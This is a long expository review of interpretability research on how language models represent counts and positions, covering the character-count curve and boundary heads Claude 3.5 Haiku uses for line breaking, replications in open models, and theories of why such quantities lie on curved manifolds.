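A counting curve was found in GPT-2 some years before the work on character counts. GPT-2 learns one vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can have in a prompt, and adds it to the vector for the token itself. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted these position vectors and found that they followed a helix. In GPT-2 small, the three dimensions containing the helix, out of 768, were enough to explain 90 percent of the variance. A human designer might instead use a single coordinate, with 0 for the first position, 1 for the second, and so on. The helix was clear in eight of the nine versions of GPT-2 that Yedidia plotted, and much fainter in the ninth, GPT-2 XL.

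Yedidia had no explanation for the shape. Readers of the post suggested that a helix makes it easy to look back a fixed number of tokens. If position p is at (cos ωp, sin ωp, cp), going back five positions always means turning by 5ω and moving down by 5c, whatever p is. A straight line has the same property, but a line with 1,024 well-separated points would be very long, while a helix can stay closer to the origin. The plots don't show whether later layers use the helix this way.

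Language models have to calculate the number of characters in the current line from the tokens. None has a table for this number like the one GPT-2 uses to look up a token's position.

### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models train on, including source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, because each token is an arbitrary number with no information about spelling or length.

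Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, decides where to end a line. Their main example is a passage with at most 50 characters per line. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the correct next token is a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

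The researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five, always breaking between words. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

The researchers first trained probes for the quantities they expected and patched the activations, but they made little progress. They were looking for numbers stored along a single direction, and they did not expect the model to represent the line width only at newline tokens. Some of their probes targeted a blend of position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly.

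The researchers got a better starting point from a dictionary of 10 million elements, learned by a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They combined the dictionary with an attribution graph, which shows how dictionary elements strengthen or weaken one another on a particular prompt. In the aluminum prompt, elements for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activated elements for the distance to the end of the line. These distance elements, together with elements for the expected word "aluminum", then activated elements that make a newline more likely.

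Even with the dictionary, the researchers had trouble telling what each element did. Judging by the texts that activated them, dozens of elements seemed vaguely related to newlines. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the elements on the wrapped texts, where they knew the character count at every token.

### Ten elements along one curve

Gurnee and colleagues found ten elements in layers 1 and 2 (numbering starts at 0) whose average strength rises and falls smoothly with the character count. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, an element that responds to roughly 35 to 55 characters was active alongside one that responds to 45 to 65. At most counts, two of the ten are active. Elements that respond to higher counts cover wider ranges, so they distinguish neighbouring counts less sharply towards the end of a long line.

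The researchers averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 to see the underlying shape. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance of these 150 averages. The averages follow a curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the other three. The curve therefore has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten elements alone, the averages followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the elements' own vectors.

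A linear probe would not have revealed these bends. A probe that predicts the count from the activations after layer 1 reaches an R² of 0.985, but the same R² is possible for points on a curve. If we space 150 points evenly along a half circle, the best linear probe for each point's position in the sequence also reaches 0.985. The coordinate parallel to the diameter increases all the way along the arc, so the probe can use that coordinate alone. A high R² shows that the count rises steadily in some direction, but it doesn't measure how far the points also move in other directions.

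The representation is less precise than one would expect from the R². Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate probe for each of the 150 counts. After layer 1, its root-mean-square error was 5 characters, although a single character can determine whether a word fits. The representation becomes more precise over the next few layers. The probes also show ringing, which results from packing a sharply bent curve into a few dimensions.

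Dictionaries of three different sizes produced elements with very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary did not divide the curve more finely. The researchers suspect the start of the line acts as an anchor, since no count can be lower than zero. The additional elements divided the data by line width instead. Of three elements that respond to about 20 to 45 characters, one is active at all line widths, one prefers long lines and one prefers positions near the end of the line. As with curve detectors, a stable set of elements would normally suggest a fixed list, but if the anchor explanation is right, a continuous curve could also produce a stable set.

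Two interventions tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional subspace. In the first, the researchers zeroed the activation's components along the main principal directions at a single early layer. Compared with removing a random subspace of the same size, this greatly increased the model's prediction error where the next token was a newline, but had little effect elsewhere. Many features can share a subspace, so removing a subspace often harms unrelated predictions. The lack of such harm here is good evidence that the model uses this subspace mainly for line breaking.

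In the second experiment, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count of 42 and adding the average vector for a different count. They did this at the last two tokens, in three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a newline. This is a cleaner test than the one on weekdays in Mistral because it left the rest of the activation unchanged, whereas Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle with its average. But the test used only one prompt, and it replaced one whole-number count with another, so it doesn't show whether equal steps along the curve have equal effects.

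### How attention heads build the count

At any token, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy method for counting characters with a single head. The head gives each token since the last newline a small fixed weight, say 0.05, and the remaining weight to the newline. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction, whose length is proportional to the token's number of characters. After tokens of 4, 6 and 4 characters, the output has length 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. After 20 tokens there is no weight left for the newline, so the head can't count any further.

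The toy head also stores every count along a single straight line. Haiku gets a curve by adding the outputs of several heads, which vary over different ranges of the count. Suppose one head's output moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) as the count goes from 0 to 20 and then stays there, while another's stays at (0, 0) until the count reaches 20 and then moves to (0, 1) by 40. Each output follows a straight line, but their sum moves right to (1, 0) and then up to (1, 1). With more heads and gradual transitions, the corner becomes a smooth bend.

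The important heads in layer 0 work much like this. Each one attends entirely to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Different heads switch at different points. Their output is a rough estimate of the character count, at about four characters per token, plus a correction for the tokens' actual lengths.

One head that the researchers describe in detail attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line. During this stretch, its output favours character counts of 5 to 20 and disfavours 30 to 80, which is reasonable because three tokens have about 15 characters on average. Later, the head spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must have about eight tokens, so the output favours a count of 40. This output shifts towards 10 to 35 if the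 tokens have fewer than four characters, and upwards if they have five or more. While the head attends partly to the newline and partly to other tokens, its output lies between the early and late estimates.

To make the corrections, the heads need the length of each token, which the model's token embeddings already encode. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, the averages lay roughly on a circle in the first two principal components and oscillated along the third. These three components captured 70 percent of the variance.

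The heads in layer 1 make similar calculations and can also use the estimate from layer 0. Their inputs are already curved, so each head's output can be a curve instead of a nearly straight line. The five main heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. This account leaves out the MLPs, whose effect on the count was a quarter as large as that of attention.

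The model appears to use a similar method to compute the line width, counting the characters between one newline and the next. It uses a partly different set of heads, probably because the current token is itself a newline and a head has to attend to the previous newline.

### Comparing the count with the line width

By this point, the current token's activation encodes the character count, and the activations at earlier newlines encode the line width. An attention head can compare the two. It multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query vector, and each earlier token's activation by another matrix to get a key vector. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's token.

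Gurnee and colleagues found several heads, which they call boundary heads, that attend strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full. They trained one probe for each possible character count and one for each possible line width, then compared the two sets of probes before and after applying a boundary head's matrices. Before, the highest cosine similarity was about 0.25, where count and width were equal. After, it was close to 1, where the width was slightly larger than the count. The head had rotated one curve to line up with the other at an offset. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

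A single circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose that every character corresponds to 2 degrees, for both the count i and the width k, and that a boundary head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. The dot product of query and key is then

cos(2(k − i − 5)°)

which is largest when exactly five characters remain. A count of 45 in a 50-character line gives 1, and so does a count of 115 in a 120-character line, so one head works for all widths. If the model stored the two numbers along single directions, the dot product would depend on i × k instead. This is 2,250 for a count of 45 and a width of 50 but 7,200 for a count of 60 and a width of 120, even though the second line is only half full.

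A boundary head rotates the count curve, and a rotation mixes the coordinates of a plane, so the head has to use those coordinates together. This kind of evidence was missing for the calendar circles, which Llama-3.1-8B does not seem to rotate when it adds months.

The six dimensions could still split into smaller features. Suppose the curve combines three circles, each in its own plane, which turn once, twice and three times as the count goes through its range. Moving along the curve then rotates each circle within its plane, so by the standard from group theory, the six dimensions split into those three planes. The actual curve is fairly close to this. Gurnee and colleagues found that sine and cosine waves of this kind explain at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components, even though they don't account for the widening ranges.

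One boundary head can't determine how many characters remain, because its output rises and falls as that number changes. For example, one head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The model uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset. In one set, the first head's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a curve in two dimensions, with the possible numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head could not produce the curvature.

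The researchers studied the representation of characters remaining for values below 40, and its first two principal components captured 92 percent of the variance. As before, removing the plane spanned by these components had a large effect only where the next token was a newline. In the aluminum prompt, moving the representation within this plane to a different number of characters remaining changed the probability of a newline.

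### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some dictionary elements become active whenever the end of the line is near, regardless of the next word. Some later elements become active only when the next word is too long for the space left, and they make a newline more likely. Others become active when the word only just fits, and they make a newline less likely.

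Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90 percent of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. They found that the two quantities are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. The activation for a particular combination is approximately the sum of the two corresponding average activations.

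This makes the decision simple. If we treat the curves as straight, the number of characters remaining is one coordinate and the length of the next word, including its space, is the other. With eight characters remaining, "aluminum" is the point (8, 9) and "tin" is (8, 4). The model should break the line when the second number is larger than the first, so one straight boundary separates the two cases. If both quantities increased along the same direction, (8, 9) and (9, 8) would both add up to 17, and no later layer could distinguish them, although only the first requires a line break.

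To test this, the researchers took the flat boundary that separates the averages in three dimensions and applied it to individual activations from real text. Given a random place where the line should break and another where it should not, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91 percent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.91). Some errors come from describing the decision in only three dimensions, and others from cases where the model predicted a different next word.

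Haiku does not seem to use the more thorough method of giving the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit. Its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without newlines. The flat boundary compares the space left with the length of one likely word, so it doesn't explain what the model does when several words of different lengths are plausible.

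### How "@@" disturbs the count

If the account of the counting heads is correct, it should be possible to disturb the count by drawing their attention away from the newline. Gurnee and colleagues looked at these heads in other kinds of text and found that some also attend to the characters "@@". In the output of Git, a program that tracks changes to source code, "@@" marks the start of a changed passage, and it can make sense to begin counting there instead of at the newline.

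The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line lengths. Heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline as it had before.

They then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Before any insertion, the probability of a newline was 0.79. Most pairs reduced it moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely token. A few pairs had a much larger effect, and most of these were related to code or used as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Half of the 180 pairs were one character repeated, but this made no clear difference. Pairs that drew more attention away from the newlines tended to reduce the probability more.

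The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one line could make the model choose that line, but not if the text after the "@@" was longer than the other line. We would expect this if the model restarted its count at the "@@".

These results support the account because the researchers chose "@@" based on the heads' behaviour before testing its effect on the output. The evidence from the other pairs is weaker, since an unexpected piece of code in a sentence might disturb both attention and the prediction for other reasons.

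### What the study left unexplained

The model has to estimate the maximum line width from the earlier lines, most of which are a little shorter than the limit. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how it combines their lengths. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

They also did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its own count, documents whose width changes, or words made of several tokens. Special cases such as Markdown links and LaTeX footnotes, where the source characters differ from those on the printed page, also remain unstudied. For parts of the task that depend on meaning, such as predicting the word "aluminum", they used only dictionary elements and did not look for a geometric description.

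Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the same model. They can only check whether open models contain the same curves and heads.

### The count curve in open models

The first reproduction attempt, Sinii's (2026) *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, is an unfinished January draft about Llama-3.1-8B. Sinii announces findings "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic", but the draft has only placeholder text where they should be.

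A month later, Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reported results for several model families. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline where a line ended, and trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count. The table shows the layer where the probe did best. The accuracies for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 are ranges across model sizes.

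| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

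The main finding holds in the models that do the task well. Their average activations for successive counts follow a smooth curve in a few dimensions. Public sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma 2 also contain elements that respond to limited ranges of counts. The 20 elements that vary most with the count peak at positions spread over almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these elements often missed their connection to counting.

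Size alone does not explain which models can do the task. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent of newlines, while GPT-2 XL, with almost four times as many parameters, predicted only 19.7 percent. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data matter more, which is plausible but untested.

The probe's R² is also a poor predictor of how well a model does the task. Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicts far fewer newlines, and Gemma-3-4B has a low R² although the Gemma 3 models do the task well. Pythia-160m may contain the count without using it to break lines, while Gemma-3-4B may store it on a curve that no single direction fits well.

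The open models differ from Haiku in two ways. In Haiku, the count is already easy to read after layer 1, but in every open model the probe did best at layer 3 or later. Three principal components captured more than 93 percent of the variance in all the open models except GPT-2, whereas it took six to capture 95 percent for Haiku's curve.

The data may explain part of this. When every line wraps at 150 characters, a line with 60 characters so far always has about 90 left, so a probe for the count is also a probe for the number remaining. Haiku represents these two quantities separately and computes the second later. A probe can distinguish them when line widths vary, as they did in the original study.

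The T-Tech researchers also measured how the curve turns in its first two principal components. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.2 percent of the steps from one count to the next turned in the same direction, compared with 80 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 57.7 percent in GPT-2, where the direction is close to random. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, a full turn took about 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. The researchers didn't repeat the measurement at other widths, so it is unclear whether the turn depends on the line width.

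All of these results are correlations. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) added an intervention. They also found the clearest count at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where a probe reached an R² of 0.86 and three components held 96.8 percent of the variance of the average vectors. Two of these components rotate as the count increases, and the third rises almost steadily. Removing the three components made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. Llama's line breaking therefore depends on this subspace, as Haiku's does on its own.

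### Is a better curve enough?

Llama's curve is less regular than an ideal helix, so Todd and colleagues asked whether making it more regular would improve the model's line breaking. On texts up to 300 characters wide, Llama's line breaks were off by 13.5 characters on average. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights in an early layer to move the layer 5 activations closer to an ideal helix, without training the model on where lines should end.

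| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error (characters) | Fit to ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix almost halved the error. Ordinary training did better overall, but when the model had at least five earlier lines as context, the two versions differed by only about 0.4 characters.

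The improvement cannot be explained only by later layers getting a better count from a cleaner helix. The version with the cleanest helix did not make the fewest errors. Todd and colleagues also copied the improved helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional subspace, or activations from later layers, recovered much of the improvement. Training towards the helix must therefore have changed something else that reduces the error.

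The result was the same for questions about months, where the relevant geometry is the set of circles Llama uses to add numbers. Training only on the circles raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, but copying the improved circles into the original model gave just 37.3 percent. In both tasks, training on the known geometry helps, but that geometry doesn't fully describe what the model uses.

### Counting down to other endings

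Boundary heads would be more important if models also used them for tasks other than line breaking. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found very similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, it almost always got the length exactly right.

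Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One has its largest output early in the sentence, another from the middle onwards, and the third right at the end. Their total output grows smoothly and peaks just before the target length, so the researchers call them countdown heads.

The heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third string will be equally long. It stores the length at the token that closes each string. To show this, Dunefsky and colleagues used prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at the closing tokens with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

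The geometry matches that of the boundary heads. The keys for different target lengths lie on one curve, and the queries for different positions lie on a similar one. The curves are aligned so that a key and a query are most similar when the position equals the target length. The same heads respond when the model formats text tables or predicts the end of a tweet quoted in a news article. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this study isn't an independent replication, but it uses a different company's model and a different task.

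To study when such curves form, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width (*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*). The curve for the character count emerged during a rapid transition in which the model also began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve took shape. This suggests that the model starts to use the curve as it forms. The experiment doesn't show that a model needs the curve to compare a count with different line widths, because the width never changed.

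It is less clear which other quantities lie on such curves. Gurnee and colleagues found similar curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of Markdown tables. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves covered by a family of dictionary elements only when the model could determine the quantity locally, from a token's identity. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

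The character count does not fit this rule, since the model has to add up the lengths of many tokens to get it. One possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Haiku has probably had far more training on wrapped lines than small open models have had on deeply nested brackets. Among the open models that Sinii and Balagansky tested, GPT-2 was the worst at the task and also had the least regular count curve.

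## Why a one-dimensional quantity is stored on a curve in several dimensions

A character count is a single number, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku stores it on a curve that bends through about six dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. One dimension is too few to distinguish 150 counts, and 150 dimensions, one per count, would use too much of the model's capacity. But months and years also lie on such curves in word models too simple to calculate with them, so the text the models learn from may be part of the explanation.

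### One dimension, six or 150

Suppose the model stored each count as a distance along one direction. To tell 42 from 43 despite noise, it would need some minimum distance between neighbouring counts, so the vector for 150 would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. This works badly in a transformer, which rescales activations to a standard length before a layer reads them, so that only angles matter. If count i is at (1, 0.1i), where the 1 stands for everything else in the activation, going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 5.6 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.03 degrees. Different spacing wouldn't help much, since a straight line covers less than 180 degrees as seen from the origin, and all 150 counts have to fit within that range.

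Boundary heads also couldn't rotate a count stored along a single direction, because a linear map can only stretch, shrink or flip it.

Giving each of 150 character counts its own perpendicular direction would make the counts easy to tell apart, but it would use a fifth of the activation space in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Superposition is less useful here than usual, because almost every token has a character count. Small counting errors would also have large effects. If the model miscounted by one, its activation would be perpendicular to the correct one, while on a curve the two would be almost the same.

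A bent curve keeps all the vectors at a similar length and still separates neighbours fairly well. If we space 150 counts around a circle of radius one, neighbours are 0.04 apart. If we add a second circle that the counts go around twice and a third that they go around three times, and shrink all three so that the vectors still have length one, neighbours are 0.09 apart, in six dimensions. The third circle alone would put them 0.13 apart, but counts of 10, 60 and 110 would land on the same point, which the first two circles prevent.

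On this account, a quantity with fewer values should need fewer dimensions. The number of characters remaining is consistent with this, since two dimensions capture most of its variation over the 40 values that Gurnee and colleagues studied. But this is only one comparison, and the two quantities also differ in how the model computes them.

### Ringing in a circle of twelve months

Gurnee and colleagues derive the shape of such a curve from the similarities a model would ideally have, with each value similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to everything else. In a version with twelve months, which is small enough to work out by hand, each month has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the months on either side and 0 with the rest.

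We can write these similarities as a 12 × 12 matrix and multiply it by a wave that goes around k times a year, in which month m has the value cos(30km°). Each month gets its own value plus half of each neighbour's, and the result is the same wave multiplied by

1 + cos(30k°)

This factor is the wave's eigenvalue, which measures how much the wave contributes to the similarities. It is 2 for k = 0, then 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13, and 0 for k = 6. Each k from 1 to 5 also has a sine wave with the same eigenvalue, so it takes two dimensions.

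Reproducing the similarities exactly takes 11 dimensions. With fewer, the best approximation keeps the waves with the largest eigenvalues. The constant wave, k = 0, is the same for every month, so it disappears if we subtract the average, as PCA does. Keeping k = 1 and k = 2 then gives a curve in four dimensions, which we rescale to length one:

(0.74 cos 30m°, 0.74 sin 30m°, 0.67 cos 60m°, 0.67 sin 60m°)

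The table shows the similarity between two months by the number of months between them. The five-dimensional version keeps the constant as well.

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (11 dimensions) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Four dimensions | 1 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.50 | −0.26 | −0.11 |
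| Plain circle (two dimensions) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 |

In four dimensions, the similarity falls to −0.50 for months that are four apart, then rises to −0.11 for months at opposite ends of the year. This oscillation, called ringing, comes from the missing waves. In the original similarity for months three apart, the k = 2 wave contributes −3/12, the constant +2/12 and the k = 4 wave +1/12, which add up to zero. The four-dimensional version omits the constant and the k = 4 wave, so nothing cancels the −3/12 from the k = 2 wave.

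The extra bends still help separate nearby months. Months two apart have a similarity of 0.50 on a plain circle but only 0.05 on the four-dimensional curve, so a probe for February is much less likely to respond to April.

Gurnee and colleagues did the same with points around a circle in 150 dimensions. When they kept only the top five eigenvectors, the similarities between points showed ringing similar to that among Haiku's vectors for different counts. In Haiku, the ringing grows stronger from layer 0 to layer 3, as the representation of the count becomes more precise.

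Ringing makes the representations of some distant values slightly similar, which could make an attention head attend to the wrong ones. The softmax in attention reduces this risk because it exponentiates the scores before turning them into weights. If a head first multiplies the similarities by 10, a key with a similarity of 1 gets about 5,000 times as much weight as one with a similarity of 0.15.

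### Points on a sphere

A network learns gradually, so it might not arrive at the best approximation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also simulated 100 points moving on a sphere in six dimensions. The points had a fixed order around a loop, and each one attracted the six points on either side of it in that order and repelled the rest.

The points settled into a rippled curve, and the similarities between them oscillated twice. When each point attracted fewer neighbours, or the space had more dimensions, the curve bent more and the similarities oscillated more. In three dimensions, the points formed a loop like the seam of a baseball, similar to the shapes that Modell and colleagues had found for colours and dates in language models.

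Crowding is therefore enough to produce ringing, but it doesn't explain why a boundary head can rotate the count. On the four-dimensional curve for months, moving forward one month always rotates the first circle by 30 degrees and the second by 60, so a single matrix works for every month. A generic curve from the simulation bends unevenly, so no single linear map moves every point one step along it. A linear map can do this for Haiku's curve, at least approximately, so Haiku's curve is more regular than a generic curve from the simulation.

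How sharply a curve should bend also depends on how finely the network has to distinguish values. Olah and Batson explored this in a toy model that they described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They trained a small autoencoder on a large number of features arranged around a circle. Each example had a random angle θ and a random strength m, and it activated only the features near θ. A feature at angle φ had the value

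m · cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

and was zero once (φ − θ)/ℓ reached 90 degrees in either direction. The length scale ℓ sets how wide an angle counts as near. With ℓ = 0.2, for instance, a feature 12 degrees from θ has half the full strength, and one 18 degrees away has none.

Olah and Batson asked why networks often cover a continuous quantity with a family of units, as InceptionV1 does with its curve detectors, when two units for the sine and cosine of the angle would be enough. As they varied the length scale, they saw what they called "emergent discretization", and they suggested that this might be what researchers mean by features. They called the results extremely preliminary and warned that the discretization at the smallest length scale might be a failure of training.

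In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah noted that neighbouring points on a manifold are almost parallel by definition, but that a model may need to distinguish them more sharply than a plain circle or line allows. He suspected that manifolds bend to produce particular distances between values.

### Distance along the curve

Modell and colleagues turned this suspicion into a theory. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For dates, the distance is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the year.

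The first hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space and that this direction changes continuously with the value. The manifold then has the same topology as the feature, so a cyclic quantity gives a loop and a quantity with two ends gives an open curve. A feature with seven separate values gives seven separate points, so the hypothesis doesn't determine whether weekdays form a continuous circle.

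The second hypothesis is about geometry. For values z and z′ that are close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors depends only on the distance d between the values, and it falls as the distance grows:

cosine similarity = g(d²)

The length of a path along the manifold depends on g only through its slope at zero. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Over a small step, the cosine similarity g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)·d², so the distance between the vectors is about √(−2g′(0)) times d. Adding up many small steps shows that any path along the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path through the feature's values.

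The theorem still holds when the curve rings. On the four-dimensional curve for months, January has a higher cosine similarity to July (−0.11) than to May (−0.50). But each month adds 0.80 to the distance along the curve, so July is correctly farther from January than May is. On a plain circle of the same radius, each month would add only 0.52.

Modell and colleagues' own explanation for the extra dimensions is that each layer starts with linear operations, so a representation is more useful if more functions of the value can be read off linearly. A short arc is enough to read off a number z between 0 and 1. Reading off z² as well requires the curve to bend into another dimension, and each higher power requires one more. Similarly, a signal read off linearly from a plain circle of months can peak once a year, but one that peaks in both March and September needs the circle that goes around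 twice a year.

They tested the theory on three quantities. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a passage into one vector with 3,072 entries. For the years of the 20th century, they used the GPT-2 small activations that Engels and colleagues had isolated with a sparse autoencoder. To measure distances along each curve, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the steps on the shortest route.

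The order of the years along the curve was almost perfect, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were spaced farther apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For dates, ordinary distance around the year gave a correlation of 0.97 without rescaling. Modell and colleagues considered the evidence for colours weaker.

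The result for years is less impressive than the correlation makes it look, because any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself will match distances perfectly on some scale. We can define that scale by the length along the curve. Modell and colleagues chose their scale after the ordinary one failed. Still, it has a simple form, and its one constant comes from outside the data.

The text embeddings matched simple distances only after PCA reduced them to a few dimensions, although the other components often showed clear structure. Modell and colleagues suggest that similarity in the model depends on more than distance on a colour wheel or a calendar. One false link between neighbouring points can also create a shortcut across the curve and badly distort the measured distances.

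### Circles from word counts

The theory of Modell and colleagues doesn't explain where a model's distances come from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, tracing the distances to how often words appear near each other.

They began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from pairs of nearby words. If P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j together and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities, the association between the words is

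M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

The association between two words is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Earlier work had shown that common embedding methods learn vectors whose dot products approximate these associations. The principal components of the vectors are therefore the main eigenvectors of M, the matrix of associations.

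The central assumption is that the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are as strongly associated as June and August. Each row of the matrix for months is then the row above shifted by one place, as in the twelve-month example. The eigenvectors of every such matrix are waves, so the months have to lie on circles that go around once, twice, three times a year and so on.

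How fast the association fades determines the size of each circle. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits well. If half a year counts as distance 1 and σ is the distance over which the association shrinks to 37 percent, the variance of the nth circle is proportional to

1 / (1 + (πnσ)²)

when there are many points around the year. If σ is three months, or 0.5, the second circle has 32 percent as much variance as the first, and the third has 15 percent. This explains why a plot of the first two components shows a neat circle, while a third component adds the ripples that Modell and colleagues saw.

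A range of years has a beginning and an end, so the waves don't complete a whole number of cycles across it and the curve stays open. A linear probe can still recover the year from this curve because it can add up the waves to approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, the probe's squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components used, or faster.

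The tests of these predictions used embeddings for 25,000 words, trained on English Wikipedia, and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. As predicted, the association between two months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the measured curves for months and years closely resembled the predicted ones. The curve for years in the word embeddings had kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about the wars make some years different from others. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model based only on geographic distance predicted the broad patterns in the first few components, including those in Gemma.

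To simplify, the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they usually predict the wrong absolute size for the waves, though the relative sizes and frequencies seem right.

Their account of years is also hard to reconcile with the logarithmic scale in GPT-2 small. If the association between two years depends only on the interval between them, neighbouring years should be equally far apart throughout the century. The discrepancy may come from different training text, or from the autoencoder that Modell and colleagues used to isolate the years. Neither paper tests these explanations.

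### A circle without pairs of months

The circle doesn't depend on how often months appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues reset the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance, and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

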